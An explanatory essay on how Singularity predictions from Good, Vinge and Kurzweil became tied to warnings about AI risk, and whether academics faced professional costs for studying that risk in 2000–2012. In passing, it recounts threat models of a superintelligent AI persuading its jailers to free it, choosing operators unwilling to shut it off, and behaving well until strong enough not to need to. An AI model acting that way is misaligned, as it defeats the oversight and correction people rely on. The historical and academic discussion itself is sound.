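# Singularity predictions and academic willingness to study AI risk

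## What was the Singularity, and how did it become tied to warnings about AI?

The Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, usually because machines have become smarter than people. A few mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and a best-selling book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public in 2005. Kurzweil expected the change to be wonderful, but other people who started from some of the same ideas warned of catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. In the 2000s, academics who came across the warning mostly came across the prediction too, often at the same event. This association may have made the whole subject look disreputable and put them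 off studying the risk. That could be true even if the sceptics were right about the machines, because it depends on how the association affected reputations and careers.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The central argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. It could design an even better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

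Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong, but the worry in his proviso did not depend on the date, and he kept returning to it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Good writing in 1959 that the explosion could end in utopia or in human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the matter. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive early, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to think about safeguards. He also explained that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and choose men who had little reason to use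 it.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set Good's reasoning out as premises that a critic could accept or reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

1. People will build AI before long.
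2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, such as a nuclear war, or a decision to stop prevents it. The last step relies on Good's idea. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, and Chalmers granted that a critic might deny this.

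Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann talking earlier about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge first used the word in a 1983 opinion article and spread it ten years later with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology, and he expected existing models of the future to stop working when it did.

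A good part of the essay is about danger, though it is often remembered for its predicted date. Vinge wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and might not be the scariest. He did not think people could keep a superhumanly intelligent machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and who, over some years of their own time, would surely find "helpful advice" to give the jailers that happened to set them free. Vinge also did not trust built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favour the rivals. He allowed that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if the brain turned out to do far more computing than most people at the time supposed.

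In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted dates by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing and other technologies. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on AI and extinction, reports that he expected 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century and put the Singularity in 2045. It also describes him as far more optimistic than Vinge about people's ability to control the machines.

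### Which of these ideas the warning needs

By the mid-2000s, the word "Singularity" covered several different claims. This annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had co-founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013). In a 2007 post on MIRI's blog, he divided Singularity talk into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

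Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. The bold version adds that progress follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can say roughly when AI will arrive. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from the present. Its bold version adds that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it would do.

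The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is the feedback loop, and its bold claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, a hundred improvements lead to 110 more, then 121, and the numbers keep climbing, but if it is 0.9, they lead to 90, then 81, and the process dies away. Much of the serious disagreement about Good's argument is over whether the true average is above or below one. People still work on this question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, breaks the loop into software, chip design and chip production, and examines which of them would be enough for a runaway.

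Yudkowsky complained that the three core claims support one another but the bold claims conflict. Extending the curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon claim that no one can forecast beyond that point and the intelligence explosion claim that progress would no longer keep a steady pace. He sarcastically added a fourth meaning, which he thought people picked up from blog posts about newspaper articles. In that version, some nerds believe that something huge and unspecified is coming, and their belief is "geek religion".

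Of the three, only the intelligence explosion is part of the argument for catastrophic risk. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarized that argument for the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They reasoned that an AI able to do AI research might improve itself faster than people could develop safety measures, though they conceded that diminishing returns would work against this. Most goals such an AI might have would not include human welfare, and it could do harm without malice because it might have other uses for the energy and other resources people need to live. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to. They concluded that human extinction was possible, and that the time to look for ways to avoid it was before anyone built such an AI.

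The paper opens by saying that the institute did not know when an explosion would occur. Its authors suspected that software was the obstacle and that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) would not remove it. Dates matter for setting priorities, since a danger five centuries away is a weak reason to hire a researcher now, but a very loose range is enough. Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries and said that precise values were not too important. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

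The warning about AI does not depend on a promise of utopia. Yudkowsky and colleagues said that if the outcome were settled in advance, good or bad, there would be no point in trying to change it. The strong version of the event horizon claim even undermines the warning, because if nothing can be known about a superhuman mind, nobody can say that most of its likely goals would be bad for us. The warning does not require an intelligence explosion either. Machines that overtook people slowly might still escape their control, and Vinge's jailers would have the same trouble with a prisoner who never got any smarter. An academic in 2006 could therefore have thought Kurzweil's 2045 prediction absurd and still considered the risk worth writing a paper about.

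### The same institute and the same stage

Few academics met the argument in that stripped-down form, partly because of where it came from. In January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a scheme to reach the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. The plan included starting a Singularity Institute. He did so that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the institute's stated purpose in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An early notice, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, put the long-term purpose more bluntly as "to directly implement the Singularity". The institute planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself.

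The organisation that became known for warning about superintelligence had set out to build one. Yudkowsky had at first assumed that a superintelligence would be a good thing and that the sooner it came the better. Some time between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that it would not necessarily share human morality. The institute's aims followed slowly, and Burden et al. say it is not clear exactly when it stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to making it safe. According to the tax filings collected in Timelines, its purpose in 2007 became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can) and to foster a research community around it. The 2010 version added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute said it existed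 to make sure that the effects of advanced AI were good for society. It also quoted a *New York Times* article on how influential Singularity ideas were in Silicon Valley, so it was still glad of the connection at that point.

Its best-known public activity, the Singularity Summit, tied the two messages together more tightly than the institute's name did. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about both human and machine intelligence, hosted the first summit on 13 May 2006. The institute co-sponsored it with Kurzweil's website and a student association for transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to extend human abilities. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. In the release, Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, says that computers will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that civilisation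 will be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. It also includes Yudkowsky's question for the day, which is how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. The event listing, Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, defines the Singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology. A Stanford professor reading this publicity would have found all three schools, with no indication that they differed.

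In a local news story that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Yudkowsky also said that superintelligence could turn out very well, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

The Summits ran every year until 2012, alternating in the later years between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which lists the talks, credits the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with founding the series, and gives the usual audience as more than 800. Kurzweil appears on all seven programmes. Some talks dealt with risk from the start, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's on AI and existential risks in 2006 and Yudkowsky's "The Challenge of Friendly AI" in 2007, but most did not. The 2011 programme included both Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in making AI friendly and the Russian project "Immortality 2045". Not all the speakers believed in the Singularity,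 and they included working scientists such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. An invitation to the 2009 Summit spurred Chalmers to think further about the subject and write his paper.

People close to the institute had mixed feelings about this. Joshua Fox, a supporter who had publicized the 2008 Summit, wrote in *The Singularity Wars*, after the institute sold the event, that it had always been off-topic. He recalled that speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and that the institute's own people only occasionally spoke about the intelligence explosion. The institute's link with Kurzweil was also looser than it looked. He was on its board for some years, but a reply under Fox's post, based on the minutes, says that because of a miscommunication he did not know this for most of that time.

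When the science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Horgan later admitted, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that the conversation went badly because of this mistake. If a reporter who covered the subject made it, a busy professor could easily have made it too.

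In 2005 the computing author and philanthropist James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that a small part of it paid for a research group under Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's *FHI Final Report* says that it was set up for only three years at first. The group had philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, an Oxford address, and a name that did not mention the Singularity. But its circle overlapped with the Singularity Institute's. Bostrom and Kurzweil had both joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in 2004, and Bostrom was on stage at Stanford the year after his own institute opened.

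### What would count as a professional cost

A professional penalty is a loss in hiring, promotion, publication, funding or colleagues' esteem that a researcher suffers, or expects to suffer, for working on a topic. The definition has to include expected losses because the expectation alone can deter researchers. For example, a doctoral student might drop AI risk because a supervisor says it will look odd on a job application, before any employer has rejected them.

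Academics are penalized for studying AI risk when they suffer for asking the question, whatever the quality of their answer. Disagreement alone is not a penalty. Chalmers reported that most neuroscientists thought forecasts like Kurzweil's too optimistic, and a neuroscientist who says so in print is doing what academics are supposed to do, as is a referee who rejects a paper on AI risk because it is weak. Mockery falls between disagreement and a clear penalty. A philosophy blog post, *The Singularity* (2012), observed that some people treated the idea "with derision" and asked why merely considering its consequences should deserve that. Derision counts as a loss of esteem because it lowers a person's standing with those who mock them, but it is less serious than losing a job.

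The best evidence would be a hiring committee that marked a candidate down for working on AI risk, a referee who called the subject unfit for a journal without faulting the reasoning, or a researcher who kept quiet about an interest in it until after tenure. A shortage of papers is much weaker evidence, because academics also avoid subjects that they find dull, see no way to make progress on, or cannot get funded.

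Even proof that researchers were penalized for discussing AI risk would not show that the Singularity was to blame, since colleagues might have disapproved of any talk of human extinction. Better evidence would be critics bringing up Kurzweil, or people finding that the same argument was better received once they stopped using the word "Singularity". The size of the penalty would also depend on a researcher's position. Chalmers was already a famous philosopher when he wrote about the Singularity, and Yudkowsky worked outside the universities, without a tenure committee to please. A young computer scientist looking for a first academic job had much more to lose than either.

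## How did academics receive Singularity predictions between 2000 and 2012?

Most academics ignored Singularity predictions, at least in print. David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* that the discussion had mostly taken place outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops that the Singularity Institute organised. He named four academics as exceptions: Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter had held symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, but the subject did not catch on at universities.

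Academics could write about catastrophe in general, though. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book about whether civilisation would survive the twenty-first century. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees recalled that he had called it *Our Final Century?*, that his publisher removed the question mark, and that the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He still became president of the Royal Society in 2005. He was already about as secure as a scientist can be, so his case is weak evidence about a junior researcher's chances, but it does suggest that writing about disaster was not disqualifying in itself.

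Academics' views are better documented from the end of the decade, when a scientific society asked AI researchers for their opinions and a journal editor then asked philosophers and others for theirs.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field. He convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including the chairs. The members were eminent and included Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; Barbara Grosz of Harvard; and Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who both later led well-known projects at Google.

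The Singularity was part of the reason for the study. In describing the panel's task, AAAI mentioned Good's work on the intelligence explosion, Vinge's work on the Singularity, popular films, and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. It asked the members to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to address in their report "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term ...".

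The members talked by email and telephone for several months, and in February 2009 most of them met for two days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place to sit and think. They also liked the symbolism, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. But they said the likeness was limited, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, just after very fast advances, while AI researchers openly called progress in their field rather disappointing.

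The panel worked in three subgroups, only one of which dealt with the Singularity. David Waltz of Columbia University chaired a group on ethical and legal questions. Its members discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage, and how people will respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired a group that AAAI lists as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence's programme note for a public briefing in July 2009, described the group in similar terms, but the August report called it a group on "Shorter-Term Challenges". Its members wanted more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on malicious software that might one day learn about its victims before attacking them.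 The report does not estimate when any disruptive advance might come.

David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the third group, on pace, concerns and control. According to Horvitz and Selman, its members noticed that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tend to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook the more ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. Horvitz and Selman described popular opinion as ranging from utopian to catastrophic, and gave Kurzweil's writing on the Singularity as the best example of the utopian view. They named no author for the catastrophic view and mentioned only people whose worries came from novels and films about robots getting out of hand.

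The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". However, the members also agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying how complex computer systems might behave would be useful for avoiding surprises. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and separate its possible forms, so that technical work could show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. Although the panel thought there was little to worry about, these proposals would have been a fair start on a research programme about catastrophic AI risk.

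McAllester did not share the overall scepticism. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the members, talked to him that summer and described the conversation in a blog post, *The Singularity*. McAllester would not give a date, but he thought the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers. Later there would be an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him telling a Pittsburgh newspaper that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

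Fortnow disagreed. He believed that people think in ways that computers never can and that there would never be a Singularity, but he still counted McAllester among the "reasonable AI folks" on the panel. A senior computer scientist could evidently hold a view that most of the panel rejected, chair the discussion of it, and keep a colleague's respect. But McAllester felt he was in a minority. He wrote on his blog that most academic computer scientists dismissed any talk of AI really succeeding, so in his experience they were sceptical well before the discussion reached superintelligence.

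Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from machine ethics, the field on which they had just published a book, had been at the panel's meeting. The list of members also included nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the panel assessed the argument about loss of control without the people who had spent the most time on it.

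### Boundary work or ordinary expert judgement?

The panel may have been doing what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists separate science from non-science in practice, rather than looking for a feature that all science has and nothing else does, as philosophers long had. Scientists do boundary work when they build a public image of science by contrasting it favourably with an activity they regard as outside it. Gieryn thought they had professional reasons to do this, because it helps them gain authority and jobs, keep both from people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference.

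One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for more public support for science. Tyndall competed with the Church, which claimed authority over nature, and with practical engineers, who seemed to manage without scientists. He described science in whatever way best set it apart from the rival he faced. Gieryn concluded that scientists redraw the boundary of science as their needs change.

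Much of the interim report fits this description. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fear of losing control to people outside AI and grouped it with science fiction. They also grouped it with Kurzweil's utopia, which is nearly its opposite, because both involve radical change and frighten people. In this part of the report, they named only Kurzweil and Asimov. They left out Good and Vinge, although AAAI had named both in its charge to the panel. Good was an eminent statistician, and readers would have found him harder to dismiss as a futurist. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman also recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and that people found them too alarmist.

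The members also had an interest in protecting their field. They had chosen to meet where other scientists had accepted a halt to their own research, and their chairs took care to explain that AI was in a quite different situation. Horvitz and Selman also wrote that some members saw a "perception of urgency by non-experts" around the study, and gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as the example. A scientific society has an obvious interest in calming public worry about its subject.

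But a simpler explanation for all of this is that most of the AI developers AAAI asked thought their systems were unlikely to run out of control, because in 2009 the systems could not do very much. They had read earlier work on the intelligence explosion before they rejected the idea. They also recommended more research on the subject, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to drive it out of their field. It makes sense for experts to tell the public when they believe a fear is exaggerated, as doctors do with health scares.

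Both explanations can be true, because scientists who do boundary work may be right about what they exclude. Gieryn mentions administrators who put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, a choice few people would want reversed. The panel is open to criticism because its chairs published so little argument. They recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain that rationale, apart from remarking that progress had been slow. They also did not answer the point that the risk might deserve attention even if it was far off. They presented the document as interim, and a final report could have filled the gap. But in 2012 the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the same text as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), with an abstract that still described the final report as not yet issued. The panel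 did have an institutional successor, the long-running project that Grosz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces back to it.

Some readers objected to the reassurance at the time. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, complained that experts were soothing the public when they should have been starting a debate. He counted Kurzweil among the calming voices because Kurzweil had said that AI would share our values by becoming part of us. This put Kurzweil on the same side as Horvitz and Selman, who had used him to illustrate a frightening extreme. Hibbard was less worried about machines escaping control than about what their owners would do with them, such as putting people out of work or equipping a dictator with a robot army.

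The 2012 reprint came with two short responses. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought that the report reflected the field's frustration after decades without the breakthrough it had hoped for. He warned that such a breakthrough might not be far away, and pointed to deep learning as a promising area. He wrote that simply dismissing the possibility of human-level machines could be a historic mistake. Vinge's response was milder. He agreed with several of the panel's points and thought that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity, because more people would get involved over time, mostly for happy reasons.

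None of this amounts to a professional penalty. The panel did not criticise any researcher, and a student who wanted to work on verifying the behaviour of AI systems could have quoted its recommendation in a grant application. But the student would also have learned that leading people in the field associated the fear of losing control of AI with Kurzweil and films, and wanted everyone to concentrate on something else. The student could reasonably have concluded that a thesis on the intelligence explosion was unlikely to impress them.

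### Chalmers and his critics

Chalmers was already famous when his article came out in 2010, but he had long been interested in the Singularity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to his critics, he recalls that he started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that one was possible, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Doug Lenat. The following year he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website. The Summit invitation prompted the 2010 article, and his television appearance suggests that he had not been hiding his views until he was famous.

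Chalmers wrote that academics had resisted the idea perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor", and that this was a shame, because a singularity would be among the most important events in the planet's history. He offered no evidence for this explanation, and it cannot be complete, because philosophers were willing to study other speculative ideas. Chalmers had made his name partly with arguments about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences, and his colleagues wrote many papers about them. Philosophers may have been bothered that the Singularity's supporters were predicting a real event, often with a date such as 2045, and that some of them looked forward to it.

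Chalmers's approach suggests that he saw this difficulty. He kept the word "singularity" but used it only for Good's intelligence explosion. He said his loose timescale made the prediction "conservative rather than radical". He also thought extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide because nobody had come close to finding the right software.

Not everyone was persuaded. Before the article came out, Chalmers gave talks on the subject at several universities. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard him at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and thought the talk was dreadful. He reasonably objected that Chalmers had not defined his terms, had given no positive reasons for his premises, and had protected them with the phrase "absent defeaters", which seemed to mean that the Singularity would happen unless something stopped it. But he also mocked Chalmers for reading too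 much science fiction, and thought that talks like this gave philosophy a bad name.

The published article addresses the most serious of these objections. In it, Chalmers defines AI, AI+ and AI++ and argues at length for each premise. He also limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they already have, because counting anything that prevents a singularity would make his conclusion nearly trivial. The article does not resolve Pigliucci's separate complaint that Chalmers had embarrassed philosophy by taking up the subject badly. This is about as clear a case of lost esteem as the period offers, though Chalmers's reputation was strong enough to withstand it easily.

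In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) recounts that the symposium on the article began at the closing celebrations of a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that the talk would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. As guest editor, Awret invited commentaries from people in many fields and accepted some unsolicited ones, and he ended up with enough for two issues.

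Chalmers counted 26 commentaries. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers (among whom he counted Kurzweil), an economist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. He judged that about four commentaries wholeheartedly supported the idea that a singularity is likely, and about eleven leaned that way or at least discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven thoroughly so. Six of the eight AI researchers were on the favourable side, a very different response from the AAAI panel's. The obvious reason is that AAAI had recruited leading members of the profession, whereas Awret was looking for people with something to say about the Singularity, who are more likely to believe in it.

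Few of the commentators wrote mainly about danger. About twelve articles were about whether a singularity, or AI itself, would ever happen, and others were about consciousness or personal identity. Chalmers listed only three that were mainly about how to get through a singularity safely. Roman Yampolskiy examined ways to confine an AI so that it could not affect the outside world. Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a slightly superhuman machine with surveillance powers that would delay the Singularity, perhaps until people understood it better. In the third, Hanson wanted legally binding contracts between people and their more capable successors.

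Hanson's main complaint was that Chalmers had not said anything surprising. According to Awret, Hanson agreed with all three premises but thought the conclusion followed from ordinary historical growth, without any special argument about machines designing machines. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and economies and cultures keep adding to what people can do together. If that went on for long enough, our descendants would be superintelligent anyway. He saw the conflicts that worried Chalmers as the usual ones between older and younger generations. Chalmers replied that Hanson had overlooked the timing. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which is a lot but far less than the gap between a mouse and a human being. Hanson found the prediction too tame, which is very different from the response a reputation trap would produce.

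The AI researcher Drew McDermott was one of the thorough sceptics. His *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (McDermott 2012) attacked the step from AI+ to AI++. As Chalmers's reply describes the objection, machines could keep improving for ever without becoming much more intelligent if each improvement is smaller than the last. For example, if the first improvement adds 10 points of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never reach 20. Chalmers answered that his argument rules this out by definition, because it requires every improvement to be of at least some fixed size. But the argument then depends on another assumption, that a more intelligent designer will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers accepted that a critic could question this, and Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher in the symposium, did so by suggesting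 that extra intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

McDermott also doubted that engineers could keep extending whatever method first produced a human-level machine. Hardware progress, for instance, depends on breakthroughs that come at irregular and unpredictable intervals. Chalmers replied that his argument needed only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. These are normal academic exchanges, in which one person points out a possible flaw and the other tries to fix it. McDermott had commented on the article before it was published, and Chalmers thanked him.

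According to Chalmers, McDermott also thought it a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity, because environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar objection, but thought the more pressing subject was our dependence on the internet. These objections were the closest that anyone in the symposium came to saying that academics should not study the singularity. Chalmers responded that the world has room for many topics. He thought that even if the chance of a singularity within a century was only 1%, at least a hundred people should think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

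Dennett otherwise said little about the intelligence explosion. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) praised the article for its clarity, then treated it as a kind of detective story in which the puzzle was how Chalmers could hold his views about consciousness. Several of the sceptics paid even less attention to the argument. Chalmers thought that only three of the seven had engaged with it in detail, and that the other four had mostly just expressed disbelief. He was hardly a neutral judge, but he had numbered the premises to prevent this kind of response.

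### Whom the symposium could help

The response to Chalmers rules out the strongest version of the claim about stigma, that the subject was untouchable for academics. By 2012 an academic could publish a paper with "Singularity" in the title in an academic journal and get serious replies from well-known people, including Dennett and McDermott, even though some of those who replied thought it was nonsense.

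The symposium is much weaker evidence about the ordinary academic. Chalmers had tenure, fame and a guest editor, Awret, who wanted to build two issues around his article. Awret said that the project suited a journal devoted to exploring controversies, and the editors of a more conventional journal might have been less keen. Many of the commentators wrote because they were asked to, which is much safer than choosing the subject yourself and submitting a paper uninvited. A commentary is also a small commitment. McDermott's was six pages long, and Dennett could write his and return to his work on consciousness, whereas a doctoral student has to spend years on a topic and then use that work to find a job. The symposium did give such a student a better source to cite, since a paper on the intelligence explosion could now open with Chalmers and not mention Kurzweil.

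## Did researchers who took AI risk seriously pay a professional price?

Several researchers say that colleagues laughed at them, or thought them mad, for taking advanced AI seriously. Researchers who lost a job or a grant, or had a paper rejected, because of it are much harder to find. But a loss of esteem can do a lot of damage without ending anyone's career, because other people see it and choose to work on something else.

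### How a reputation trap works

The philosopher Huw Price calls such a subject a reputation trap. He got the idea from cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, at about room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists concluded that the effect wasn't real, though a few scientists have kept working on it. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) reprints a 2015 essay in which Price tried to explain why almost nobody else would look at their work.

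Once a topic has a bad enough reputation, scientists think less of anyone who approaches it with an open mind, not only of those who believe in it. Scientists with standing to protect therefore keep away. Most of those who remain have already lost their standing or never had any, and colleagues discount their evidence because of who they are. Anyone who glances at the field sees few respectable names, supposes that respectable people had good reasons to leave, and thinks even less of the next person who takes up the topic. Price complained that this reasoning is circular, because scientists ignore new results on the grounds that they "know" cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because other people's experiments failed a generation ago.

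Some of the losses in cold fusion were definite. Two Swedish physicists reported that a journal's editors would not send their paper out for review. A journalist proposed Price's essay on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

AI risk in the 2000s had some of the same features. Its best-known advocate, Yudkowsky, never attended college, which Scientific American mentioned when introducing him. The most visible event where he spoke also had talks about immortality. Professors outside the field would have seen few people in it with careers like their own.

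A bad reputation can be deserved, and the phrase "reputation trap" comes from a case, cold fusion, in which the majority may well have been right. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to Price on the blog Why Evolution Is True, sided with the physicists and pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce. Price had hoped that the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi would prove the sceptics wrong, but he conceded in 2019 that this had not happened. That same year, a Google-funded team reported in *Nature* that it had looked hard for cold fusion and found no evidence of it. Price still thinks the field is promising.

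Price also accepts that reputation traps are useful in ordinary science, because they help keep it stable. He objects to them only where wrongly dismissing an idea would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. He thinks a new source of clean energy is one such case and a warning of catastrophe may be another. So a person could agree that AI risk was in a reputation trap, and that this was bad, while thinking the warnings were probably mistaken.

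A trap can also last when many people are privately interested in the subject. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that forty computer scientists would like to work on AI risk, but each will do so openly only when enough respectable colleagues already are. The boldest needs one such colleague, the next boldest needs two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs forty. Everybody is waiting for somebody else, so nobody starts. Anyone who counts papers will find none and conclude that nobody is interested.

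If a famous professor who does not care what people think then starts work alone, the boldest of the forty joins, making two people. That is enough for the next researcher to join, and so on until all forty have. But if the third researcher had been slightly more nervous and needed four colleagues instead of three, the field would have stopped at three people instead of growing to forty-one, because none of the remaining thirty-eight would join so few. This would happen even though private opinions were almost identical in both cases.

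Ridicule matters in this example because it raises the number of colleagues people want for company. A student who has seen a friend laughed at may want five when two would otherwise have been enough. The example also suggests why one distinguished supporter can make a huge difference or hardly any, depending on how nervous the next few people are.

In 2012 Price was planning what became Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He remarked to Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey", and Rees agreed but said this was why the project was important. They decided the centre could act as a "reputational counterweight", using Cambridge's good reputation and their own to offset the poor reputation of these subjects.

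Cold fusion offers some evidence that this can work. After the Google-funded team published its results, the European Union funded two research projects on the subject, worth about €4 million and €5.7 million, and its description of one mentioned Google's involvement. The team had not found any cold fusion, so the evidence for it was no better than before, but a large and respected company had been willing to investigate it.

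### Being thought crazy

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told *DeepMind: The Podcast* in February 2022 that the whole notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. He said that people in the field had rolled their eyes and walked away from him several times, and that some of them had later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

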